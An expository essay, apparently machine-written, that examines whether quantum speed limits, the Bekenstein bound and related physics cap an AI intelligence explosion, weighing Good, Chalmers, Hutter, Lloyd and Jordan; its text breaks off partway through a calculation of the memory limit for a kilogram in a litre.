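# Can Physical Limits on Computation Cap an Intelligence Explosion?

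## The question and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability far beyond the human level, in which AI systems themselves improve AI. People disagree on whether it will happen, how fast it would go and where it would end. Physics bears most directly on the last question. Computers are physical objects, so quantum mechanics, relativity and thermodynamics restrict how much information they can hold, how quickly they can process it and how much heat they give off in doing so. Some writers infer that runaway self-improvement must therefore stop. Whether that follows depends partly on the physics and partly on what "stop" means.

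### Good's argument and the speed explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

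The argument's weak point is an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false for reasons unrelated to physics. In Chalmers's example, the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. The improvements never end, but they compound to only about 21% above the starting point. An explosion could fail in this way long before it reached any physical limit.

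A related idea concerns hardware. Computing speed has doubled at fairly regular intervals for decades. Suppose that each doubling takes two years of work, and that human-level AI systems running on the newest chips take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

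and within those four years speed passes every finite value. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985, and Chalmers calls the outcome a speed explosion.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter warns against treating a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, as if it were already an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society runs on a computer that keeps getting faster, and the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside the simulation seems to slow down. Outside observers see them live faster but make the same decisions they would have made at the original speed. Similarly, in a world where the only task is tic-tac-toe, a player can easily learn perfect play, after which faster hardware adds nothing.

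The distinction between speed and intelligence can be overstated. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, points out that even human-level thinking would be more effective at a thousand times the speed, and imagines a machine scientist that goes from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Against slower rivals or under a deadline, speed gives many of the same advantages as intelligence. But the physical limits apply to speed and storage, and extending them to intelligence requires a further premise.

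### Bits, operations and entropy

The unit of information is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A switch that is either on or off holds one bit. Eight such switches hold eight bits and have 2^8 = 256 possible settings. A logical operation is a basic step that turns some bits into others. For example, NOT flips a single bit, and AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. Everything a digital computer does is a long sequence of such steps.

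People who measure AI computation use a larger unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip typically needs hundreds or thousands of logical operations to carry it out. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP. Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ten doublings are almost exactly three orders of magnitude, since 2^10 = 1,024.

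Entropy connects information with matter. Suppose a system with a known energy and volume could be in any of N microscopic states that some measurement could in principle tell apart. If all of them are equally likely, the system's entropy is log₂ N bits. The eight switches have 256 possible settings, so their entropy is eight bits when nobody knows how they are set. A box of gas works the same way, but its molecules have an immense number of possible arrangements. Physicists usually write the formula as S = k ln N, where Boltzmann's constant k converts entropy into units of heat divided by temperature. In these units, one bit is about 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

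A memory cannot store more different messages than it has distinguishable states, so a limit on its entropy also limits the information it can hold. The Bekenstein bound, which limits the entropy of a system of given size and energy, therefore applies to computers. The Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit, is also based on the link between entropy and heat.

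### The uncertainty principle in its two forms

In classical physics the count N would be infinite, because a single particle in a box could be at any of infinitely many positions, and each position could stand for a different message. Quantum mechanics rules this out through the uncertainty principle, which Werner Heisenberg published in 1927. The more precisely a particle's position is defined, the less precisely its momentum (mass times velocity) is defined, and vice versa.

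The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* retraces the thought experiment behind it. A microscope looks at an electron using light of wavelength λ, which enters the lens anywhere within an angle ε. The laws of optics allow such a microscope to fix the electron's position only to within about

δq ~ λ / sin ε.

The light also knocks the electron, and since nobody knows at what angle within ε the light came in, the size of the knock is uncertain by about

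δp ~ h sin ε / λ,

where h is Planck's constant, roughly 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Light of shorter wavelength improves the position and worsens the momentum. When one multiplies the two uncertainties, the wavelength and the angle cancel, which leaves δq · δp ~ h. Physicists have since derived the relation, in an exact form, from the mathematics of quantum states, with no microscope in it. A particle confined to a box, with a limited range of momentum, therefore has only a finite number of distinguishable states.

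Heisenberg wrote down a companion relation for energy and time, δE · δt ~ h. It matters more for computing speed, since it lies behind Bremermann's limit, an estimate of the greatest processing rate per kilogram. It also needs more care, because quantum theory treats time differently from position. Position is measured on the particle, and the theory represents it by an operator, a mathematical object used to calculate the possible results and their spread. Time in the ordinary theory is a number the experimenter reads off a clock separate from the experiment, so it has no quantum spread for an uncertainty principle to describe. Wolfgang Pauli showed that a well-behaved operator for time would require energies with no lowest value. Real systems have a lowest energy, so one cannot simply invent such an operator.

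In *The Time-Energy Uncertainty Relation*, Busch (2007) surveyed attempts to give the relation a precise meaning and concluded that several versions hold in particular settings, but none is as universal as the relation for position and momentum. An accurate measurement of energy need not take a long time, contrary to one popular version. Busch works through a counterexample by Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm, in which a probe particle interacts briefly with the object being measured. If the interaction is strong enough, the probe can register the object's energy to any accuracy in an arbitrarily short time.

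In another version, δt is the time a system needs to change appreciably, such as the time a moving wave packet takes to shift by its own width, and δE is the spread in the system's own energy. *Tightening Time-Energy Uncertainty Relations* (2020) reports that this version is widely accepted as a bound on the minimum time in which a quantum system can evolve. Physicists call such bounds quantum speed limits. This is the version that applies to computers, because a logical operation is a change from one distinguishable state to another.

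According to *Time-energy uncertainty relation in nonrelativistic quantum mechanics* (2024), the proposed time-energy uncertainty relations either do not concern physical time or reduce to the older Einstein–Planck rule that energy is proportional to frequency. That would change the interpretation of these relations considerably, but it would probably matter less for computing, because more energy would still correspond to faster oscillation.

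### The argument for a ceiling

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. A region of space with a given size and energy can hold only a finite number of bits.
2. A system with a given energy can perform only a finite number of operations per second.
3. Greater intelligence eventually needs more bits or more operations per second.
4. So an intelligence explosion must end.

A 2023 post to the Extropy mailing list, *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, explicitly infers a physical bound on intelligence from the limits on computing speed and memory that the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated.

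The physical premises limit computation for a given volume and a given energy, so they set an overall ceiling only if a growing AI cannot keep acquiring more of both. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter turns into computers of the same quality. A limit per litre or per joule stops an inward explosion, but an outward one ends only when the accessible matter runs out. The speed of light restricts how quickly an outward explosion can spread.

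The premise about intelligence is less certain than the physics. The mailing-list post calls intelligence only "to an extent" a function of computation and memory. Better software can get more out of the same number of operations, but how much more is disputed. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computational resources implausible, even with improved algorithms. Davidson and colleagues think that software improvements alone could be equivalent to many orders of magnitude of extra computation before they run out. If they are right, a machine could reach a hard limit on operations per second before making most of its gains in intelligence.

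### What "cap" can mean

The claim that physics caps an intelligence explosion may mean only that growth cannot be infinite. Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, and both he and Chalmers expect the laws of physics to rule one out. But a finite limit might hardly change the schedule. If the speed explosion described above had a ceiling of about a thousand times the starting speed, the machines would reach it after ten doublings, a day and a half before the four years are up. Good's argument did not need infinite growth either. As Loosemore observes, Good never tried to show that improvement would continue without limit.

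A more ambitious claim is that growth stops at a level low enough to change what people should expect or prepare for. That claim requires a numerical estimate of the level. Loosemore counts a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, and the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis as machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. A ceiling would have to lie within two or three orders of magnitude of the human level to prevent an explosion in Loosemore's sense. Chalmers doubts that it is anywhere near that low, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to the upper bound. His reasoning is plausible, but it does not replace a calculation of where the ceiling lies.

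Finally, a cap may be something that slows growth before it reaches the ceiling. Davidson and colleagues remark that simplified models of an intelligence explosion go to infinity, but that real progress will plateau and could slow long before it reaches any physical limit, because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors. The height of the ceiling does not determine how fast AI approaches it. The takeoff, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, could last decades under a very high ceiling or weeks under a fairly low one.

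Most of the dispute comes from confusing these meanings. Someone who has shown that infinite growth is impossible may then write as if machines will stay near the human level. It is equally mistaken to conclude that nothing will slow growth because the limit is far away.

Writers on the question also consider different kinds of limit. An ultimate limit follows from quantum mechanics, relativity or gravity and applies to any computer, while a practical limit applies to a particular kind of hardware, such as silicon chips. The physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts argues in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that unbounded computation does not exist and that the cycle of self-improvement will therefore stop. Loosemore argues that the limit is too high to matter, since a thousandfold rise would still fall well below it. Others argue that practical limits apply first. They mainly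 dispute forecasts of a very fast takeoff, such as the one that *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues against, in which a machine goes from the capability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days or hours.

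## The case for a ceiling on processing speed

The argument for a ceiling depends on how many operations per second a given amount of energy allows. The values physicists have proposed since the 1960s agree to within a factor of four. The later values rest on theorems about how fast a physical system can change. Nobody seriously disputes these theorems, but it is less clear that they also limit how fast the system can compute.

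### Bremermann's estimate

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann published an early estimate in 1962. A computer has to represent information physically, and Bremermann supposed that it does so with energy. A part of the machine that holds a small packet of energy δE stands for 1, and an empty part stands for 0. A machine of mass m has a total energy of at most mc², where c is the speed of light, so it has room for at most mc²/δE such parts, each holding one bit.

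Smaller packets give more bits but take longer to read. Bremermann took the uncertainty relation for energy and time to mean that measuring an energy to an accuracy of δE takes a time of at least h/δE. In that time the machine can read at most mc²/δE bits, so its rate is at most

(mc²/δE) ÷ (h/δE) = mc²/h bits per second.

The packet size cancels out, and the result for one kilogram is c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, now called Bremermann's limit. By "processing" Bremermann meant sending bits through the channels inside a machine, such as the connection between memory and the arithmetic unit. The mass had to include the machine's power supply.

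Bremermann wanted to show how little brute force can achieve. He quoted an estimate that chess has 10^120 possible move sequences. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit for ten billion years, would process only about 10^92 bits. He concluded that hard problems would require better methods as well as faster machines. This is weaker than the claim that intelligence has a ceiling, since a good method does not have to examine every possibility.

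Bremermann called the limit a conjecture, and his argument for it had gaps. The most serious is the inference that a more accurate energy measurement must take longer. Aharonov and Bohm's counterexample shows that reading a small packet of energy need not be slow. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls Bremermann's reading of the time-energy uncertainty relation a fallacy and mentions other criticisms. One is that many different states can share the same energy, so counting energy levels can miss some of the messages a system could carry. It was also unclear what a limit on transmitting bits implies for a machine that transforms them.

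### From measuring to changing

The later results are quantum speed limits, which do not involve measurement. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats them as having a different purpose from uncertainty relations.

Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The 0 and 1 of a reliable memory cell are orthogonal. A quantum state in general is a combination of parts, each with a definite energy, and each part behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. If the system has probability p₁ of having energy E₁, probability p₂ of having energy E₂ and so on, the overlap between its state now and its state after a time t is

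S(t) = p₁ e^(−iE₁t/ħ) + p₂ e^(−iE₂t/ħ) + …,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The overlap starts at 1, and when it reaches 0 the system is in an orthogonal state. If only one energy is present, there is a single hand. It turns, but the size of the overlap stays at 1 and no measurement can reveal any change. A system changes only when hands turning at different rates get out of step.

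This is why the first speed limit uses the spread of energy. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm derived it in 1945. Let ΔE be the standard deviation of the system's energy. One can picture the present state and the later state as two arrows with an angle between them, which grows by at most ΔE/ħ per second. Orthogonal states are a right angle apart, or π/2, so the time T needed to reach one satisfies

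T ≥ πħ/2ΔE.

The Mandelstam–Tamm bound alone does not set a speed ceiling for a machine with a fixed supply of energy, because the spread in energy can be large even when the average is small. Suppose a system has one chance in a million of holding a million units of energy and otherwise holds none. Its average energy is one unit, but its spread is about a thousand. Making the chance smaller and the energy larger, while keeping the average at one unit, increases the spread without limit, so the bound on the time falls towards zero.

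Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed this loophole. Their proof is short. For any x that is zero or positive,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Put x = Eₙt/ħ for each energy in the system and average over the probabilities. The cosines add up to the real part of S(t), the sines add up to minus its imaginary part, and the terms in x add up to Et/ħ, where E is the average energy. This gives

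Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When the system reaches an orthogonal state, both parts of S are zero. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so

T ≥ πħ/2E.

The inequality for the cosine fails for some negative values of x, so one has to measure E from the system's lowest possible energy, its ground state. In the example with the rare burst of energy, the bound based on energy spread becomes useless, but the bound based on average energy keeps its original value.

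A system has to obey both bounds, so the longer of the two times applies. Physicists at first assumed that a system could achieve this combined minimum, according to another review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017). *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) shows when it can. Only equal combinations of the ground state and one higher level reach the minimum exactly, and in these states the spread and the average are the same. For every other ratio of spread to average, no state reaches the minimum, but some come arbitrarily close. The combined bound therefore cannot be tightened for a given spread and average.

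Lloyd's example of a system that reaches the limit is a NOT operation on a qubit, or quantum bit. The logical states 0 and 1 are both equal combinations of a lower and a higher energy level, and differ only in whether the levels' clock hands point the same way or opposite ways. The higher level's hand turns faster. When it has gained half a turn on the lower one, the qubit has gone from 0 to 1, and after another half turn it is back at 0. If the gap between the levels is 2E, the average energy above the ground state is E, and gaining half a turn takes exactly πħ/2E.

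In *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (Physics Today, 2009), Levitin called the bound "an absolute law of nature, just like the speed of light" and said it applies to any hardware or algorithm. That is a fair claim about changes of state.

### A one-kilogram computer at the limit

In 2000 Lloyd turned the theorem into a figure for a whole machine, a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If every operation takes some part of the machine to an orthogonal state, then a part with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram has an energy of

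E = mc² ≈ 9.0 × 10^16 joules,

so the rate is at most

2 × (9.0 × 10^16) ÷ (3.14 × 1.05 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Since ħ = h/2π, this is 4mc²/h, four times Bremermann's limit. The estimates differ only in what they count as a step.

| What counts as one step | Greatest rate for energy E | Rate for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| One bit read or transmitted (Bremermann) | E/h | 1.4 × 10^50 per second |
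| One move along a long series of new states (Margolus and Levitin) | 2E/h | 2.7 × 10^50 per second |
| One flip back and forth between two states (Lloyd) | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10^50 per second |

The middle row comes from a second result of Margolus and Levitin. A system that keeps moving to new states can go only half as fast as one that alternates between two. They use this slower rate to conclude that an extra joule can never speed up a computer by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. The factor of two, which Lloyd acknowledges, makes no difference to any argument about an intelligence explosion.

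Dividing the work among more processors does not help. Suppose the designer shares the energy E equally among N logic gates, the components that carry out single operations. Each gate now has E/N, so its fastest operation takes πħN/2E, which is N times as long. There are N gates, and the total is

N × 2E/(πħN) = 2E/πħ,

the same as before. A one-kilogram machine could in principle put all its energy into one gate that runs 5.4 × 10^50 times per second, or run 10^30 gates at 5.4 × 10^20 operations per second each. The second arrangement suits problems that split into many independent pieces, and the first suits problems in which each step needs the result of the last. Cao, Chen and Li (2008), in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem*, point out that this bookkeeping works because average energies add up across the parts of a machine. Spreads do not. The total spread of N identical,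 independent gates is only √N times the spread of one, so nobody could hand out a fixed budget of spread in the same way.

The laptop's limit rests on the very generous assumption that E includes all the energy in its mass. Margolus and Levitin specify that E should be measured from the lowest energy the system can reach. A kilogram of silicon that has to remain silicon cannot release the energy in the mass of its atoms, so almost none of the 9 × 10^16 joules would count. Lloyd similarly notes that nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is locked up as mass and performs no logic. Reaching 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second would require converting the whole machine into usable energy while still controlling it precisely, and he offers no assurance that anyone will ever manage it.

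The limit also concerns the energy a machine contains, which it need not use up. A qubit that flips at the limit, for example, still has all its energy afterwards. Landauer (1991) recalls in *Information Is Physical* that many people thought the uncertainty principle obviously implied a minimum energy loss for very fast steps, and explains that it does not.

### Evidence from real devices

Experiments on small systems can come close to these bounds. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in *Science Advances* that observed a crossover between quantum speed limits. The crossover is possible because either the energy spread or the average energy can set the stricter bound, depending on the system's state.

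Ishida and Hasegawa (2025), in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, turned the bounds around and used them to estimate energy from time. They rented time on an IBM quantum processor, ibm_torino, whose users can see how long a whole job takes but not what happens inside. To time a single NOT gate, which lasts nanoseconds, they submitted circuits that repeated the gate up to 500,000 times and measured how the running time grew with each added gate. The slope gave 32 nanoseconds per gate, the same as IBM's own calibration data. A flip that fast needs an energy of at least

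πħ/(2 × 32 nanoseconds) ≈ 5.2 × 10^-27 joules.

Published drive strengths for similar qubits correspond to energies between 3.3 × 10^-27 and 3.3 × 10^-26 joules, so the gate seems to run within about a factor of ten of the quantum speed limit. The fastest two-qubit gate, at 70 nanoseconds, gave a similar result. This evidence is indirect, because Ishida and Hasegawa assume that the bounds hold and take the comparison energies from other devices, as IBM does not disclose the energies for its own.

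This comparison also includes only the energy of the interaction that flips the qubit, not that of the chip and the refrigerator around it. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) use the same accounting in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* when they state that quantum computers reach the bound. An ordinary electronic gate is much less efficient because it moves millions of electrons for one flip. A computer can therefore be near the limit for a tiny amount of energy while remaining far below the limit for a kilogram of matter.

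The average-energy bound is harder to apply to such devices because Margolus and Levitin's proof assumes that the system's Hamiltonian, which specifies its energies and determines how it changes, stays constant. Engineers operate real gates with pulses that rise and fall. Ishida and Hasegawa note that the spread-based bound still holds in this case, but the average-energy bound then applies to an equivalent constant Hamiltonian, which only approximates the real one. This is probably a minor problem for a ceiling on computers in general. If the machine includes the pulse generator and the power supply, as Bremermann's did the power supply, nothing outside it is left to vary its Hamiltonian.

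### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's calculation treats the shortest time to reach an orthogonal state as the shortest time for an operation. Stephen Jordan, then a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) that the two are different. He describes a computer that obeys both speed limits yet completes any number of operations in roughly the minimum time its energy allows for flipping one bit. Its Hamiltonian is constant, so the complication about pulses does not explain the result.

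The design builds on one by Richard Feynman. The computer has a data register and a clock register, and the clock's position x records how many of the G operations have taken place. Feynman chose the Hamiltonian so that operation x acts on the data when the clock moves forward from x − 1 to x, and is undone when the clock moves back. The computer needs no external pulses to drive it. Together, the clock and data behave mathematically like a single particle moving along a line of G + 1 positions, and the data register holds the answer when the particle reaches the far end.

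If the particle sat at exactly one stop at a time, every step would take it to an orthogonal state, because a measurement can always distinguish stop 5 from stop 6. Jordan instead starts it as a wave packet spread over about G stops. When the packet moves one stop, almost all of it still overlaps with where it was, so the state hardly changes. The packet has to move by about its own width, or about G stops, to become orthogonal to its starting state, and by then it has carried out about G operations.

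Part of a broad packet would start at stops where some of the program had already run, and part would finish before the last operations. Jordan solves this by adding about G stops at each end of the line where nothing happens to the data. The packet starts in the first idle stretch, crosses the program and ends in the last idle stretch. It passes through about three orthogonal states, corresponding roughly to before, during and after the program, however many operations the program has. The packet also widens as it travels, so in a worked example he doubles the length of the idle stretches. A measurement at the end then finds the complete answer with a probability of at least 88%.

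If the interactions between the qubits have a fixed strength, the average energy and the energy spread both fall as 1/G², while the journey time grows as G². The number of operations per second falls as 1/G. Since energy falls faster than speed, operations per second *per joule* grow in proportion to G, with no upper limit. A second version of the design keeps the speed constant while the energy spread falls as 1/G, but its average energy above the ground state is not low.

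With such a small spread in energy, the time of any particular operation is extremely uncertain, by far more than the interval between one operation and the next. The operations still happen in order because these uncertainties are correlated. Similarly, a passenger who does not know when a train left cannot say when it will reach any station, but still knows the order in which it will reach them.

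Jordan's result doesn't affect the theorems of Mandelstam, Tamm, Margolus and Levitin, but it shows that they don't imply a maximum number of operations per second. The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 assumes that they do. Jordan's result can only raise or remove the ceiling, so it doesn't support the view that physics will stop machines early.

### How far the objection reaches

Other papers also indicate that Lloyd's bound depends on the assumption that each operation takes a system to an orthogonal state. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives an elementary example in which a single qubit passes through non-orthogonal states to solve a problem faster than the bound would permit for classical hardware. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, study theories that treat black holes as quantum computers. They distinguish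 gates that take a system to an orthogonal state from "simple" gates, which change it only slightly, and observe that Lloyd's derivation covers only the first kind. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021), a review, reports that some black-hole models in that field violate the bound, and also names the orthogonality assumption as a condition of Lloyd's argument.

A theorem from August 2026 helps to show why small steps need so little time and energy. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, bounds the time needed to change the average reading of a measurable quantity. The product of time and average energy must be at least about 0.17ħ(Δ/σ)², where Δ is the change in the reading and σ is half the quantity's full range. Because of the square, a change one tenth as large may need only a hundredth of that product, and Nasr proves that no bound proportional to the change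 can hold for every state. A proportional bound does hold if the quantity starts with a definite value, as an ordinary bit does when it is definitely 0.

That exception suggests a reply on Lloyd's behalf. Jordan himself says that each logic gate in a classical computer takes the system to an orthogonal state. The cap of 2E/πħ operations per second therefore holds for classical computers, and for any quantum computer whose gates each flip a qubit completely. Reilly and Lloyd still use the cap in 2025, and they derive it for operations that can flip a bit. The reply is sound, but it leaves open that a different design could avoid the cap, which makes the cap a practical limit rather than an ultimate one, however high it may be.

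It is unclear whether anyone could build Jordan's design. In 1991, Landauer identified the main danger in Feynman's version. An electron wave traveling through a slightly irregular crystal is partly reflected at each irregularity, and in one dimension the part that gets through shrinks exponentially with distance. If the energy of the computer's state depended even slightly on its exact pattern of bits, the packet would scatter in the same way and might never arrive. Dissipating energy would suppress the reflections, but it would also destroy the undisturbed quantum motion the scheme relies on. Jordan considers it an open question whether computing at vanishing energy can be made to tolerate noise and imperfect construction. The basic version of the clock also needs about one extra qubit for every operation in the program, and more compact clocks require interactions among more qubits at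 once.

*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) describes computers whose control system exploits quantum effects, while the data can remain classical. Woods derives a quadratic advantage in running time, as a function of power, for every algorithm. These machines still produce heat and need cooling. The result is another reason to doubt that one conversion rate between energy and speed applies to all computers, though it does not refute the speed limits.

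### What might restore a ceiling

Jordan does not believe that computing speed is unlimited, but he thinks that deriving a limit requires assumptions beyond a fixed amount of energy. One candidate is a limit on the strength of the interactions between qubits. If that strength is fixed, his machine needs less energy as programs grow longer, but it doesn't get faster. To make it arbitrarily fast at constant energy, he would have to strengthen the interactions in proportion to G or G². He leaves open whether a cleverer design could avoid this.

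The speed of light gives a more concrete limit, because two qubits cannot interact faster than a signal can cross the gap between them. If the gap is about the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, light takes about 3 × 10^-19 seconds to cross it, so a pair of neighbours can perform at most about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. A litre packed at that spacing holds 10^27 qubits and could perform roughly 10^45 operations per second in total. This limit is well below Lloyd's figure, but it applies to matter at ordinary density. Qubits that are farther apart interact more slowly. A signal takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the whole litre, a distance of about ten centimetres.

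Packing the qubits more tightly would raise the limit, but energy may matter again here, because resolving smaller distances takes higher energies. Jordan cites methods for simulating particle collisions in which the useful density of qubits grows only as a power of the available energy. The most fundamental restriction he mentions is the Bekenstein bound on the information in a region of space. He warns that it may not be valid to calculate a maximum density from that bound and then a maximum speed from the density, because at such densities gravity becomes a quantum phenomenon and it is no longer clear what it means for two qubits to be a certain distance apart.

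## The case for a ceiling on what fits in a volume

The Bekenstein bound, which Jordan mentions as a possible source of a speed limit, is mainly a limit on memory. It limits a kilogram of matter in a litre to about 10^42 bits. The bound is well established in at least one precise form, but it is a poor guide to how much a kilogram could store in practice.

### Why the number of states is finite

A quantum particle confined to a line of length L behaves like the vibration of a guitar string. A whole number n of half-wavelengths has to fit into the length, so the wavelength is 2L/n. The particle's momentum is h divided by the wavelength, or nh/2L. If the momentum cannot exceed p in either direction, n can be at most

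2Lp/h.

The position has a range of L, and the momentum runs from −p to p, a range of 2p. The number of states is therefore the product of the two ranges divided by h, or one state for each cell of size h. In three dimensions, each direction contributes a factor of h to the cell size, so there is one state per h³.

For example, an electron in a channel 10 nanometres long, with at most one electronvolt of kinetic energy, has 16 states, enough for four bits. The electron can also be in infinitely many combinations of these states, but no measurement can reliably distinguish more than 16 alternatives. A fifth bit requires a channel twice as long or four times the energy.

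Similar reasoning suggests a limit on the information in a whole system of radius R and energy E. Suppose the system consists of light. The longest wave that fits inside has a wavelength of about 4R. A photon's energy is hc divided by its wavelength, so each photon has at least about hc/(4R) of energy, and the system can contain at most about 4RE/(hc) photons. If each photon adds no more than a few bits, the system can hold at most a small multiple of RE/(ħc) bits.

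The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an exact version in 1981:

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc.

Here S is the entropy, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, and E is the system's total energy, including its mass energy. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. The limit is proportional to radius times energy, so doubling the radius without adding energy only doubles the limit, although the volume grows eightfold. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, remarks that the bound holds mainly because of the uncertainty relations, as long as there are not too many kinds of particle.

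### Lowering a box into a black hole

Bekenstein reached his formula by a different route. Witten (2024) recounts in *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* that Bekenstein's adviser, John Wheeler, had raised a puzzle about black holes. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. Someone who throws a cup of tea into a black hole seems to break this law, because the tea's entropy disappears from the outside world.

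Stephen Hawking had just proved that, in classical general relativity, the area of a black hole's horizon (the surface from which nothing can return) never shrinks. Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy in proportion to this area. Hawking later fixed the constant, which makes the entropy

S = kA/4ℓ²,

where A is the area and ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. This is an enormous amount. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has about 10^18 times the entropy of the Sun itself. Bekenstein then conjectured a generalized second law, in which the entropy of black holes plus the entropy of everything outside them never decreases.

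The bound comes from a thought experiment about violating this law, which *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Bousso, 2018) describes. An experimenter slowly lowers a box of energy E and radius R on a string towards a black hole of mass M. The descending box does work at the top of the string, like the weight in a grandfather clock, and this reduces the energy it can add to the black hole. If the box's centre could reach the horizon before the experimenter let go, the box would add no energy, so the black hole would not grow. The box's entropy would then be lost without any increase in the black hole's entropy to compensate.

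A box of finite size cannot do this. Its centre can get no closer to the horizon than R before the lower side starts to go in. At that distance the box still adds a mass of ER/4GM, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. A black hole's entropy is 4πkGM²/ħc, so it rises by

(8πkGM/ħc) × (ER/4GM) = 2πkRE/ħc.

If the generalized second law holds, the box cannot have contained more entropy than that. G and the black hole's mass both cancel, so the limit depends only on the box and applies even if the box never goes near a black hole.

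The thought experiment started a long controversy. William Unruh and Robert Wald argued that known quantum effects near the horizon already protect the second law, so no new limit on boxes is needed. Certain cavities also appeared to be counterexamples, because their energy is slightly negative when they are empty. This makes the limit negative, and even an entropy of zero exceeds it. Bekenstein replied that E must include the mass of the cavity's walls. Bousso considers this defence risky, since hardly any system could come close to a bound that includes the mass of every container.

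The right value of R for objects that are not round was also unclear. Bekenstein used the radius of the smallest enclosing sphere, but the experimenter could lower a thin slab flat side down, which brings its centre much closer to the horizon. The limit is then πkEw/ħc, where w is the slab's thickness. For a kilogram spread into a slab one millimetre thick, this comes to about 10^40 bits. When Bousso asked about the choice of the sphere, which gives a weaker limit, Bekenstein answered that he had meant the bound as a "rule of thumb".

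### The holographic bound is a different limit

Popular accounts often treat the Bekenstein bound and the holographic bound as the same, but the holographic bound does not depend on energy. It limits the entropy in a region to a quarter of the region's surface area in Planck units, kA/4ℓ², which is the entropy of a black hole that just fills the region.

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2007) gives a short argument for this ceiling in *Information, information processing and gravity*. He imagines sending a spherical shell of energy at the speed of light towards any system that has not collapsed into a black hole, with just enough energy to make the combination collapse. The system cannot react before the shell arrives, because no signal can outrun the shell. The result is a black hole with a known area and entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the original system cannot have had more entropy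 than the black hole.

The two bounds agree only for a black hole. A body of radius R that has not collapsed has an energy below c⁴R/2G. Putting that maximum into the Bekenstein bound gives the holographic bound, so the Bekenstein bound is stricter, and can be far stricter, for any lighter body of that radius. For a litre, the holographic bound is about 7 × 10^67 bits, but reaching it would require a black hole of that size with seven times the mass of the Earth.

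The holographic bound, which grows with a region's surface area A, is looser than it needs to be for ordinary matter. Hsu describes an argument by Gerard 't Hooft, who counted only states with too little energy to have already collapsed into a black hole. In a region of radius R, the entropy of hot radiation at temperature T grows as T³R³ and its energy as T⁴R³. Keeping the energy below the point of collapse limits the entropy to about A^(3/4) in Planck units, or on the order of 10^50 bits for a litre.

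The holographic bound is also less well established. Hsu's argument assumes the generalized second law, which, according to Bousso, physicists have proved only where gravity's quantum effects are small. String theory supports the holographic idea with explicit models in which everything inside a space corresponds to a theory on its boundary, but these spaces have a different large-scale shape from the observed universe.

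### A kilogram in a litre

A sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, and a kilogram has an energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules. The Bekenstein bound is therefore

(2π × 0.062 × 9.0 × 10^16) ÷ (3.16 × 10^-26 × 0.693) ≈ 1.6 × 10^42 bits,

where 3.16 × 10^-26 is ħc in joule-metres and 0.693 is ln 2.

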